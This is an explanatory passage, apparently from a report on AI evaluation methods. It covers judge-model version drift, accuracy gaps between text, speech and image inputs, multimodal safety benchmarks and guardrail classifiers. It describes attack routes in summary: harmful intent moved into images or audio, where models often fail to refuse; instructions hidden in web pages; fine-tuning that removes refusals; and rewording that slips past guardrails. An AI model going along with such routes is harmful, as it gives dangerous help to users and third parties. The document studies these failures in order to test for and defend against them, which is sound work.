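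Its third remedy is to use only requests whose replies are easier to judge. Keeping the 41 easiest of the 100 requests raised the judges' average accuracy to only 70%. Even that figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the requests and calculated the accuracy from the same labels. The selection also changes what the test measures. If subtle propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence, a test of easy requests will contain less propaganda, and a model that has become worse at handling propaganda may get the same score as before.

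Adding more judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Three of the four judges were right about 51% to 59% of replies overall, but only 17% to 30% of the replies that all the other judges got wrong. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found the same problem when they took several votes from one judge. A small Qwen3 model picked the better of two answers 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with a majority of five. Rewriting a judge's prompt can fix known errors, but *PromptOps* warns that it can also cause new errors on cases the judge used to handle well.

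### When the judge is replaced

The judge is usually a commercial or open model too, so it also gets new versions. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt. They compared which proposals each version ranked in the top 30%. Repeated runs of one version also select somewhat different proposals, so the last column shows how much of the change exceeds that variation.

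| Judge | Average score of the new version | Top 30% that changed | Change beyond repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (interval includes zero) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The average score is a poor measure of how the grading changed. Gemma's average barely moved, but the new version scored weak proposals much lower and strong ones higher. No single adjustment of the old scores can reproduce that. The new Mistral version gave 93% of proposals the same score, so it could hardly rank them. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so a reader who checked only the comments would have noticed nothing wrong. The same version still separated good code reviews from bad ones, so a judge has to be checked on the kind of text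 it will grade.

These results don't show that newer judges are generally stricter. GPT-5.5 scored proposals more strictly than GPT-5.4, by 0.73 standard deviations. A third of the proposals switched between passing and failing, and recalibration reduced this to 19%. DeepSeek's larger "pro" model was more lenient than its "flash" model. Yang and colleagues found that newer judges are not reliably more accurate either. Across successive releases of MiniMax models, accuracy on pairs of answers never changed by more than 2.2 points, and no change was statistically significant. The latest version still reversed 14.7% of its verdicts on one dataset when the two answers swapped places.

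Zhang and Yang propose a trial of about 200 judge calls on 48 proposals of known quality before adopting a new version of a judge. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the tester should reject it. If it ranks the proposals in a different order, the tester should rescore the old material or keep the old judge. If it only shifts all scores up or down, recalibration is enough. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing results from the three open-weight pairs, then applied them unchanged to the GPT and DeepSeek pairs. They confirmed the diagnosis for the GPT pair by rescoring the full set of proposals with both versions, but did not repeat that check for DeepSeek.

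Changing the judge and the model under test together mixes up their effects on the score, just as changing the model and the harness together does. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies this by regrading the same replies with a smaller judge model, or with the same judge model and a stricter prompt. Because the replies are identical, any change in the scores must come from the judge. A tester can also grade the old model's saved replies with two judges to see how far their scores differ. Someone still has to label a sample of the new model's replies by hand to find out which judge is more accurate on them.

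## Does a text test measure the same ability when given as speech or images?

Most of the tests discussed so far use text, but people also talk to models and send them photographs of homework. If a tester reuses a text question as speech or as a picture, the model has to recognise the words before it can work on the answer. A voice assistant may also have to start replying within seconds, while a text model can reason for a minute first. The new form can also lose or add information. For example, 1/(x + 1) read aloud is "one over x plus one", which could also mean 1/x + 1, and a recording of "nice work" can reveal sarcasm that is not apparent in the text.

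### The modality gap

To measure the effect of the new form, researchers give a model the same questions in both forms. These are matched items, and the difference in accuracy between the forms is the modality gap. If *T* is 1 for a right answer from text and *S* is 1 for a right answer from speech (0 otherwise), then

modality gap = (1/n) × [ (*T*₁ − *S*₁) + … + (*Tₙ* − *Sₙ*) ]

The gap between a model's text and speech accuracy is the share of questions it gets right only from text, minus the share it gets right only from speech. Questions with the same result in both forms don't affect the gap.

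*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that accepts both text and speech, on 1,000 puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. The model solved 233 puzzles only from text and 107 only from synthetic speech. The result therefore changed on 340 puzzles, about a third of the total, but accuracy was only 12.6 points higher on text because gains and losses partly cancelled out, as they did between the versions of GPT-5.

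The gap also depended a lot on the type of puzzle. In a separate run, accuracy on navigation puzzles was 58.0% both as text and as speech. In "Web of Lies" puzzles, people in a chain say whether the previous person tells the truth. Accuracy on these fell from 89.6% as text to 52.0% as speech, close to the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. The relative difficulty of the puzzles changed, so there is DIF between modalities. The spoken test depends more on some skill that Web of Lies needs, perhaps keeping track of names, and less on others.

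### Mathematics problems as pictures

In *VisTIRA*, Khaki, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran the same comparison with images. They took about 5,000 problems from NuminaMath, a collection that ranges from standard exercises to olympiad questions. A language model converted each problem into LaTeX, a typesetting language, and software rendered it as a clean image. GPT-5 solved 79.9% of the problems from text and 73.9% from images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller open model, solved 64.2% and 58.8%.

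The paper concludes that smaller models have larger gaps, but the results for these two models don't support that. GPT-5's gap was 6.0 points and Qwen's was 5.4, a difference well within sampling error. In logits, GPT-5 also lost slightly more (0.34 against 0.23).

Two small models from the newer Qwen3-VL family had gaps of only 2.2 and 1.1 points, which Khaki and colleagues attribute to better vision components and training. That explanation is plausible, but they tested these models on a subset of 814 problems, where a gap of 1.1 points is a net difference of nine problems. The smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, also scored 86.5% on the text version, well above GPT-5's score on the full set, so the subset was probably easier or graded differently. The newer models may have smaller gaps, but confirming this would require running all four models on the same problems.

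Khaki and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write and run short programs while solving problems, which raised its picture score to 61.0%. They count this as narrowing the gap. However, programs may help just as much with written problems, and without a text score for the trained model, which they don't report, readers can't tell whether the gap narrowed.

### How much depends on the rendering?

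The size of the gap also depends on how the tester draws the text. *VISTA-Bench*, by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), contains 1,500 questions, each as text and as a picture of that text. Two-thirds of them also come with an ordinary image, such as a photograph or diagram, which stays the same in both versions. A vision model rated how faithfully each picture reproduced the text, and people checked those with low ratings.

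Liu and colleagues tested more than 30 models, and nearly all did worse when they had to read the question from a picture.

| Model | Text | Picture of the text | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 81.9% | 80.3% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5% | 57.8% | 11.7 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 67.2% | 64.1% | 3.1 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 61.9% | 61.6% | 0.3 |
| NEO-9B-SFT | 59.5% | 28.5% | 31.0 |

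GPT-5.2 scores 2.3 points higher than GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking on text but 6.3 points lower when the same questions are shown word for word as images. NEO scores close to MiMo on text but does little better than guessing on images. So a text ranking isn't a reliable guide to which model to use for screenshots.

For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, the gap grew to 7.7 points with very small type and 9.2 with a font that imitates brush handwriting. With larger type or standard fonts it almost disappeared, and in some settings the model did slightly better from pictures. Much of this model's gap therefore comes from legibility. But in preliminary tests on existing benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B still did worse from pictures at the best font size.

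A clean rendering is better for measuring reasoning, because small type makes the score depend on reading ability too. Renderings that are harder to read may be closer to real use for a product that people will use to photograph worksheets. Khaki and colleagues simulated such photographs by adding blur, noise and slight rotation. GPT-5's score fell another 1.3 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's did not fall, but real photographs vary more than these simulated ones.

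### Did the model misread, or reason worse?

A model that fails on a spoken question may have misheard it, or it may have heard every word and then reasoned less well than it would have from text. A transcription control helps to separate these explanations. The tester runs a separate program that converts the recording or picture back into text, then gives the transcript to the model. The gap splits into two parts:

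text − direct = (text − transcript) + (transcript − direct)

"Direct" is the score when the model is given the speech or picture itself. The part in the first brackets comes from errors and lost layout in the transcript. The rest is what the model loses by working from the speech or picture instead of the transcript.

| Model and test | Original text | Transcript | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, NuminaMath pictures | 79.9% | 77.5% | 73.9% |
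| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, NuminaMath pictures | 64.2% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VISTA-Bench | 59.1% | 56.0% | 52.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, VISTA-Bench | 59.3% | 56.9% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, spoken puzzles | 72.7% | 67.4% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, spoken MMLU questions | 73.5% | 59.2% | 70.2% |

In four of the six rows, the transcript closes about half of the gap or more. GPT-5, for example, regains 3.6 of the 6.0 points it lost. So the words could be recovered from the picture, but GPT-5 did not make full use of them.

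The second part includes the model's own misreadings as well as any worse reasoning, since the separate program may read better than the model does. To isolate reasoning, a tester could ask the model to write its own transcript and then answer from that in a fresh conversation. If it does well from its own transcript and badly from the picture, poor reading is an unlikely cause of the gap. This test isn't conclusive, because a model may read more carefully when its only task is to transcribe.

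Scores also depend on the quality of the transcript. The VISTA-Bench figures in the table come from the best of three transcription programs. With Tesseract, an older one, Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 33.2%, far below its direct score. Liu and colleagues argue that models must process text and pictures of text differently, because even the best transcripts did not restore the full text score. But a model that receives a transcript is working from text, so the remaining loss must come from mistakes or missing structure in the transcript, or from some other difference in the prompt. The gap between transcript and picture scores (3.7 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 6.7 for InternVL3.5-8B) is better evidence for their view, although it could also arise because the transcription program reads the pictures better than the models do.

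The last row of the table shows how the control can fail. On spoken MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 11 points lower from the transcript than from the recording. A check of 200 recordings found recognition errors in only about 3% of words, so poor recognition is not an obvious explanation. Hsu and colleagues point out that a transcription pipeline also changes how the question is presented to the model, including how the answer options are marked, so they don't treat the differences as separate causal effects. Before using a transcription control, a tester should check that transcripts keep the layout of the original questions.

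Hsu and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the internal activity for spoken and written versions of a question became similar in the middle layers. In the last layers, the two versions differed in how strongly the model favoured the right answer over the best wrong one. This would fit a model that understands the spoken words but uses them less well. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers sorted the questions by which version the model had answered correctly, and a model about to give the right answer will usually favour it in its last layers. In Qwen2-Audio, the internal activity for the two versions never became clearly similar, which suggests a failure at an earlier stage.

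A simpler experiment changed only the recordings, playing them 1.2 times faster. Qwen2.5-Omni then solved 61 of 178 puzzles that it had previously solved from text but not from speech. Its overall accuracy rose by only 2.2 points because it also got some puzzles wrong that it had solved at the original speed. Recording speed can therefore affect a speech score, much as font size affects an image score.

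### Voice assistants compared with other text models

The largest published gaps come from comparisons that change both the model and the form of the question. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) built VERA, a set of 2,931 spoken questions adapted from five text benchmarks. They removed questions that depend on diagrams or require listeners to remember too much, and rewrote the rest so they could be spoken, for example by changing "≥" to "greater than or equal to".

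On 115 problems from AIME, GPT-5 scored 74.8% from text, while OpenAI's voice model GPT-realtime scored 6.1% from speech. Averaged over all five subjects, the best text model scored 54.0% and the best voice model 11.3%. These differences combine two effects:

text model on text − voice model on speech = (text model on text − voice model on text) + (voice model on text − voice model on speech)

Only the second pair of brackets is the modality gap. The first is a difference between two models, and VERA doesn't measure it because Lin and colleagues did not give the voice models written questions. They reasoned that a voice model would still favour fast replies when given text, so its text score would not show what is achievable. They also say their study is not a controlled experiment.

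The measured gap between text and speech depends heavily on which text model is the baseline. GPT-4o, an older text model in the same study, solved 12 of the 115 AIME problems (10.4%), and GPT-realtime solved 7 (6.1%). The gap is 68.7 points with GPT-5 as the baseline and 4.3 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o may not be the right baseline either, but the comparison shows that the larger gap could come mostly from GPT-5 being much better at math.

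Lin and colleagues also built a system that transcribes the question, has GPT-5 solve it, and uses a second model to turn the solution into speech. It scored 59.1% on AIME, so using GPT-5 for the reasoning recovered 53 of the 68.7 points lost. They attribute most of the remaining loss to the second model, which sometimes contradicted GPT-5's reasoning. On tasks that required an exact string, the system scored 0.2%, compared with 80.8% for GPT-5 alone. Having to answer in speech can therefore cause errors too, even when the model understood the question.

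The system took 10.5 seconds on average to start replying, compared with 2.7 for GPT-realtime, so the extra time might explain part of the difference between them. Lin and colleagues doubt that more time would help, because a "thinking" mode in another voice model, Audio Flamingo 3, increased the delay from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds without raising accuracy. But that model solved none of the AIME problems in either mode, which makes it a poor test of whether a stronger model would benefit. VERA is good evidence that voice products in 2025 were much worse at hard questions than the best text models, but it doesn't show how much of that gap was due to speech.

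In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) used a closer baseline by comparing each speech model with the text model it was built from. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 3.1 points lower than its text model on average across six sets of general questions, and 19.7 points lower on spoken mathematics. For Kimi-Audio, the gaps were 3.5 and 29.2 points. A gap estimated on easy questions may therefore not hold for hard ones. The 512-token limit on mathematics answers may explain part of the larger gap.

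Even when a speech model is compared with the text model it was built from, the difference in scores may not come only from the switch to speech. On one set of questions about everyday physical tasks, Kimi-Audio scored 14.8 points higher from speech than its original text model did from text. Speech is unlikely to make such questions easier, so the extra training used to build the speech model probably improved its answers.

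Cui and colleagues also built a speech model that passes a transcript to the language model as ordinary text, along with a compact summary of how the speaker sounded. Its average gap was 0.7 points on the general questions and 5.0 on mathematics. Extra training on question answering may have contributed to these results, but they suggest that large gaps are avoidable with speech input.

### When the questions are different

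When a test contains both written questions and questions with pictures, the difference between the scores on the two kinds is easily mistaken for a modality gap. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) reports results for an open model on 14 exam papers for US nuclear reactor operators. These contain 697 usable multiple-choice questions, some of which can't be answered without a diagram, such as a plan of pipes and instruments.

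Suppose a model scores 85% on the written questions of such an exam and 70% on those with diagrams. The 15-point gap might reflect trouble with images, but the diagram questions may also cover harder topics. If human candidates score 80% and 72% on the same two groups, then 8 of the 15 points could be due to the questions, leaving 7 that may be specific to the model. This assumes that harder topics lower human and model scores by the same number of points. A direct test would be to describe each diagram in words and ask the same question again, although a good description may make the question easier by pointing out which valve matters.

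The total score can hide failures on questions with diagrams. Candidates need 80% to pass, which is 40 right answers on a full paper of 50 questions. If ten of the questions had diagrams, a model could get all ten wrong and still pass. A separate score for those questions is needed to show that a model can read plant diagrams.

VISTA-Bench also compares unmatched groups of questions. Across 18 models, the average gap was 15.2 points on questions without an image and 10.5 on those with one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the image helps models work out the meaning of a question that is hard to read. They may be right, but the two groups contain different questions on different subjects. Testing this would require showing models the same questions with and without their images.

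### Questions that don't need the picture

Withholding the images also reveals the opposite fault, which is that models can pass some image tests without them. For example, a question might ask which organ is enlarged in an X-ray but list only one organ that an X-ray would normally show. A model can also answer from general knowledge or because the question was in its training data. Its score can then be mistaken for evidence of visual understanding.

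In an image-removed control, the tester runs the whole benchmark again without the pictures and tells the model to guess if necessary. Without that instruction, a model may score zero by replying that it can't see an image, which would make the pictures look more important than they are. The table shows scores for two invented models on a test with four answer options per question, where random guessing scores about 25%.

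| | With pictures | Without pictures | Gain from the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Model B | 65% | 35% | 30 points |

Model A has the higher score, but most of it doesn't depend on the pictures. Assuming the pictures don't cause either model to miss questions it got right without them, they let A solve a quarter of the questions it had missed (10 of 40) and B nearly half (30 of 65). Model B is probably the better choice for reading unfamiliar images.

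The NuminaMath experiment included a version of this control. GPT-5 scored 76.4% with both the picture and a transcript, and 77.5% with the transcript alone. The picture added nothing, as one would expect for problems that began as text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 58.8% with the transcript alone to 63.9% with both, presumably because it could use each to correct errors in the other. The same image can therefore be redundant for one model and useful to another, so the result of a control run on an old model may not apply to a new one.

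The equivalent for speech is to keep the words and remove the sound. Hsu and colleagues did this with 2,420 questions from MMSU, a benchmark in which stress, intonation, emotion or background noise can determine the answer. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher from the recordings than from text alone, and MiniCPM-o scored 26.9 points higher. Some of that advantage came from how the models formatted their answers, but models should score higher with the recordings on a real listening test. A text version of MMSU would be a different test because it leaves out the information that the questions are about.

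It is fairer to keep all the questions and report every model's score with and without the pictures than to delete the questions that a model answers correctly without them. Deleting the questions that one model can answer without the pictures lowers that model's score more than others', as AFLite did with text. A single run would also remove many good questions by chance, because a model guessing among four options will get a quarter of the questions right. Asking each question four times, with the options in a new random order each time, and deleting only those the model always gets right reduces that share to about 0.4% (0.25⁴) if the guesses are independent.

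## Does a text safety test still apply when a model takes or makes images and sound?

The easiest way to turn a text safety test into one for speech or images is to read its prompts aloud or draw them as pictures. This shows whether a model that refuses a harmful request in writing also refuses it in the new form. It misses cases where a question and a picture are each harmless alone but dangerous together, and cases where the harm comes from a picture the model makes, such as a forged document.

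### Harm that depends on the picture

*When Helpers Become Hazards* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for directions to a street and attaches a photo of a badly flooded road. Neither the text nor the photo breaks a rule, but a reply that only gives directions could get the person hurt.

Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, sort recent benchmarks by which part of the input is openly harmful. (The examples in the last two rows are invented.)

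| Text | Image | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | A request for directions, with a photo of a flooded road | SIUO, part of HoliSafe |
| Harmless | Harmful | A question about swapping the parts of "this mechanical item", with a photo of a firearm | VLSBench, MM-SafetyBench, FigStep, part of HoliSafe |
| Harmful | Harmless | A request for help with robbing a bank, with a photo of a street | Part of HoliSafe |
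| Harmful | Harmful | The same request, with a photo of a gun | Part of HoliSafe |

A text-only test covers only openly harmful text. If a tester puts the test's words into a picture, the picture counts as a harmful image, but the test still contains no photos of firearms or flooded roads.

In a pilot test, Xiao and colleagues got safe responses to 98.3% of requests when the text stated the danger, but only 53.3% when the danger was in the image. They then read 200 unsafe replies from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. In 37% of these, the model ignored the dangerous thing in the picture, and in the other 63% it responded to it without recognising the danger. For example, it identified the "mechanical item" as a firearm and then gave advice on swapping its parts. Better image recognition would therefore prevent only a minority of these failures.

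The researchers also extracted a pattern of internal activity from text requests that the model reliably refused. Adding this pattern while the model processed risky combinations of text and image made it more likely to refuse them. It often increased refusals of harmless requests too, but much less at some layers. So the model seems to have a refusal response that pictures often fail to trigger, and a text test can't reveal this failure.

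The correct response can change with the type of input. Lou and colleagues built SaLAD, a set of 2,013 everyday questions with real photos, and had annotators check that the text alone did not reveal the risk. When the situation is dangerous, a reply passes only if it names and explains the danger, so a bare refusal fails. HarmBench always counts a refusal as correct. If a model refuses 60 of 100 dangerous questions, gives a proper warning on 30 and misses the danger in 10, it scores 30% under SaLAD's rule and 90% under a rule that accepts refusals.

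The best of 18 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 57.2% of the dangerous items, and the average was 30.65%. Most models passed more than 95% of the harmless items, so they were not refusing everything. These are older models, and current ones may do better. A high refusal score on a text benchmark would not have predicted how well the tested models warn people.

### When failing to understand looks safe

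Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested changes of form in *Omni-SafetyBench* by putting each of 972 harmful requests from existing benchmarks into 24 forms, which gave 23,328 items. Four forms use text, image, video or sound alone, eight combine text with one other input type, and twelve combine text and sound with an image or video.

Models often understand speech and pictures less well than text, which makes safety scores hard to interpret. A model that can't make out a harmful request can't help with it, so it looks safe. Suppose two versions of a model each receive 100 harmful requests as speech:

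| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests understood | 30 | 90 |
| Harmful replies, all to understood requests | 12 | 27 |
| Harmful replies as a share of all requests | 12% | 27% |
| Harmful replies as a share of understood requests | 40% | 30% |

The new version looks more than twice as dangerous if the tester counts all requests. But when it understands a request, it is less likely to give a harmful reply. Pan and colleagues therefore measure

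conditional harm rate = harmful replies to understood inputs / understood inputs

To find out which inputs a model understood, the researchers ask it separately to describe what it sees or hears. Five language models vote on whether the description matches the original request, whether the model's reply to the request was harmful, and whether that reply was a refusal. On a sample of 500 replies, their verdicts about harm agreed with people's 89.6% of the time.

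The old version gives only 12 harmful replies per 100 spoken requests, which is the rate that matters to someone deciding whether to keep using it. The conditional rate is a better guide to what will happen once the model gets better at understanding speech, provided it responds to the newly understood requests as it does to those it already understands.

Comparing conditional rates can still be unfair, because each model is scored on a different set of requests. If the old version understands only short, blunt requests, its 40% applies only to those. It would be fairer to score both versions on the requests that both understood. The description test can also misjudge what a model understood. If a cautious model refuses to describe a disturbing picture, the judges may record that it did not understand, and the item drops out. Some of the failures that Xiao and colleagues read also suggest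 that a model may mention a gun when asked to describe a photo but ignore it when answering a question.

### More modalities, or just less text?

The table shows conditional harm rates for six of the eleven models that Pan and colleagues tested.

| Model | One modality | Text and one other | Text, sound and image or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
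| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% |
| Unified-IO 2 | 60.3% | 57.8% | 64.9% |

With one modality, the two Gemini models give harmful replies at nearly the same rate. With three, the newer model gives them more than twice as often as the older one. VITA-1.5 has the lowest rate of the six models with one modality but a higher rate than Qwen3-Omni with two or three.

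Pan and colleagues also combine the harm rate with the refusal rate, again counting only understood inputs:

safety score = (1 − harm rate) × (1 + 0.5 × refusal rate) / 1.5

A second score measures how consistent the safety score is across the 24 forms. Only Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni exceeded 0.6 on both scores. Unified-IO 2 had the highest consistency, 0.83, because it was about equally unsafe in every form. Some of the published safety scores are doubtful. For Gemini 3 Pro with three modalities, the harm rate of 27.5% and refusal rate of 63.5% give a safety score of about 0.64, but the paper reports 0.75. Averaging over the twelve forms can't explain a difference that large, so the harm rates are probably a better basis for comparison.

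The paper concludes that safety falls as the number of modalities rises, and notes that seven of the eleven models did worst on a three-modality form. But half of the 24 forms have three modalities, so five or six models would do worst on one of those by chance. The harm rates support the conclusion better, although VITA-1.5 did no worse with three modalities than with two.

"One modality" also includes images, video and sound alone, so the table does not isolate text. Pan and colleagues give separate text results for MiniCPM-o 2.6, along with results after two kinds of safety training:

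| Form of the request | Original model | Trained on text (HH-Harmless) | Trained on text and images (VLGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 15.6% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Text and speech | 49.8% | 26.8% | 16.9% |
| Text and a picture of words | 62.3% | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Text, speech and a picture of words | 61.3% | 40.1% | 25.2% |

For the original model, adding speech to the picture made no difference to the harm rate. Most of the increase came from moving the harmful content out of the text. Text training lowered the harm rate in every form, not just text. But the two trained models would score the same on a text test, even though one gives harmful replies to picture requests three times as often as the other.

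### When the output is the harm

Some models produce images as well as text. If someone asks one to edit a photo and the result is a convincing fake of a real event, the picture is harmful even if the request sounded innocent.

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 6,802 scenarios covering seven tasks. In four tasks, the model creates an image from a description, edits a picture, combines two pictures, or edits a picture in several steps. In the other three, it writes text in response to text, an image or both. Three language models judged whether each output was harmful.

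For GPT-5, the paper reports an average rate of harmful outputs of 8.1% on the text-output tasks and 33.0% on the image-output tasks. The second figure seems to be a mistake. GPT-5's rates on the four image tasks average 30.4%, while 32.97%, the exact figure in the paper, is the average for Gemini 2.5 on the text tasks. The gap is still about 22 points, but the form of the output is not the only difference between the two groups:

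- The harms differ. Only the image tasks cover copyright and people's likenesses, and only the text tasks cover cybersecurity, privacy and economic harm.
- The judges follow different instructions for images and text.
- GPT-5 mostly declined text tasks in its own words, but on image tasks a system outside the model blocked the request.

For Gemini, Lee and colleagues also used different models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures and Gemini 2.5 Pro for text. The results are good evidence that, at least in these scenarios, people can get harmful pictures from these products more easily than harmful text. They don't show how much of the difference comes from the output form.

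Comparisons within each group are fairer because the tasks aim at the same harmful results. GPT-5 produced harmful text in 6.2% of cases when the request was only text, and in 12.7% when the harm depended on text and image together. The 12.7% is the average of three judges' figures (5.1%, 9.5% and 23.5%), but each judge found the rate to be roughly twice as high as with text alone. On the image tasks, GPT-5's rate rose from 26.4% for a plain description to 34.8% for combining two pictures.

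The open models showed the opposite pattern. When combining pictures, they produced harmful results in 27.6% of cases on average, compared with 39.2% for the commercial models. OmniGen2, for example, fell from 55.8% on plain descriptions to 26.1%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the open models often misunderstood these instructions and produced something harmless by accident. This can't be confirmed from UniSAFE's scores, because they aren't limited to inputs the models understood.

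Its severity ratings do help distinguish models that refuse requests from models that don't understand them. A refusal counts as 0, a harmless output as 1, and a harmful one as 2 or 3. On requests given as an image, the open model Show-o had no harmful outputs and an average rating of 1.00, so it almost never refused, which suggests that it did not understand the requests. GPT-5 averaged 0.42 on the same task, with 5.5% harmful outputs, so it must have refused more than half the time.

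Show-o's successor, Show-o2, had a harm rate of 13.2% on that task. On text requests, the rate rose from 15.5% for Show-o to 54.1% for Show-o2. Lee and colleagues found no working safety filter in any of the open models, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the developers weakened the model's safeguards. The researchers suggest that part of the increase comes from changing the base model from Phi-1.5 to Qwen2.5. The new version may be better at carrying out requests that the old one would also have accepted.

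### Do safety classifiers carry over?

Many companies also use a guardrail, a separate classifier that screens inputs for harmful content. The evidence that safety training carries over between modalities is stronger for guardrails. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) built one on Qwen2.5-Omni and trained it on text, images, video and audio. To test transfer, they repeated the training, leaving out one modality each time. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the guardrail flags (100 is perfect).

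| Modality tested | Included in safety training | Left out of safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Image | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

Leaving a modality out of training lowered the score by at most 3.4 points. Audio was an exception. Its score was low with or without audio training and slightly higher without it, so the low score doesn't show failed transfer. Zhu and colleagues explain that one of the audio tests consists of written prompts read aloud, and that the version trained without text did badly on it. That version had trained on audio, so its result lowered the "included" score for audio. The paper's published averages, 81.8 and 79.4, leave out audio. With audio, they are 77.5 and 75.8.

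This is strong carry-over, but the conditions were favourable. Qwen2.5-Omni could already process all four modalities, so the guardrail had to learn only what counts as harmful. The experiment also tested each modality separately, so it doesn't show whether a guardrail trained on separate texts and images would recognise harm that arises only when the two are combined.

Zhu and colleagues did test the complete OmniGuard on such combinations and report high accuracy. But two of their three benchmarks, MM-SafetyBench and Video-SafetyBench, contain only unsafe items, so a guardrail that flags everything would score 100%. A guardrail that flags nothing can also score well. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta designed for conversations about images, classified every item as safe when it received images alone, but its accuracy on one benchmark was 75% because three-quarters of the items were safe.

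Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-UBench*, checked for both faults when they compared 15 general models and guardrails, including OmniGuard. They collected about 184,000 items, 22% of them harmless, from 37 sources. They found that large general models can be good at spotting harmful content without being trained as guardrails. Dedicated guardrails still had trouble with sophisticated attacks and with harmful intent hidden in a combination of modalities.

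Wang and colleagues also ran two tests of whether guardrails flag items for the right reasons. In the first, they replaced texts, pictures, recordings and videos with blanks of the same size or length, much like the image-removed control for ability tests. A guardrail should label a blank safe if any text left beside it is harmless. In the second, they paired harmless media with harmless wording that often appears in known attacks. The guardrails raised many false alarms in both tests.

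A guardrail that reacts to familiar wording can score well on an old set of attacks without interpreting the pictures or recordings in them. Its score may then drop when attackers change their wording, even if the guardrail and the input types stay the same. Wang and colleagues trained three of the guardrails on separate items from the same sources as the benchmark, which may give those three an advantage over guardrails from other developers.

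## What should be checked again before an old benchmark is used on a new system?

A review of an old benchmark has to start with the threat model, because a guardrail's score can drop when attackers change only their wording. The threat model states who might cause which harm, with what access, through which inputs and against which safeguards. Developers often don't write it down, but readers can usually reconstruct it from the test items and the harness.

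### What did the old test assume?

A hypothetical refusal test from 2024 sends 300 harmful requests to a chatbot, each as one typed English message, and reports the share of harmful replies. Its owner now wants to use it on a voice assistant that can search the web and send emails.

| | Old test | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | A user who asks for something harmful | Also a stranger who hides instructions in a web page |
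| Access | The company's chat window | Also a service that lets customers fine-tune the model |
| Tools | None | Web search and email |
| Input channels | One typed message | Speech, long conversations and web pages |
| Harms | A reply with dangerous instructions | Also a harmful email, or speech that imitates a real person |
| Safeguards | The model's own refusals | Also a filter that reads a transcript of the user's speech |

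Most of these changes add dangers that 300 typed requests can't reveal. The assistant could refuse every request and still obey an instruction hidden in a web page. If customers can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, a refusal rate measured beforehand no longer describes the model they use. The filter should also be rechecked, because typed requests always give it a perfect transcript, while transcripts of real speech will sometimes have the key word wrong.

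The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, asks for a similar comparison. Testers must elicit at least as much capability from a model as the relevant misusers could, and must test it with tools and surrounding software that match its expected use. An unchanged test harness that met both conditions in 2024 can fail to meet them two years later.

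*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) discusses an assistant built into clinical research software. Its behaviour can change with a new model release, but also with changes that are easy to overlook, such as edits to a prompt template or updates to the documents it searches. Zhou also counts advice outside the product's purpose as a risk. An assistant meant for questions about software settings should decline to recommend a treatment, even if the recommendation is correct. A general refusal test would probably count that recommendation as harmless, so the test can suit one product but not another built on the same model.

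### Does the metric still support the decision?

The old test scores each reply separately. That makes sense if a user asks once and gives up, but many attackers will retry. If a model gives a harmful reply in 0.5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 9.5% chance of getting at least one harmful reply (1 − 0.995²⁰). For an assistant with tools, it may make more sense to score the whole task, since one harmful email among 50 harmless steps is still a harmful result.

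A threshold also depends on how people use the product. Suppose the company accepted a limit of 1% when its chatbot received 1,000 harmful requests a day, which allowed ten harmful replies. If the voice assistant receives 50,000 harmful requests a day, the same limit allows 500. The company might still accept that, but it has to decide again.

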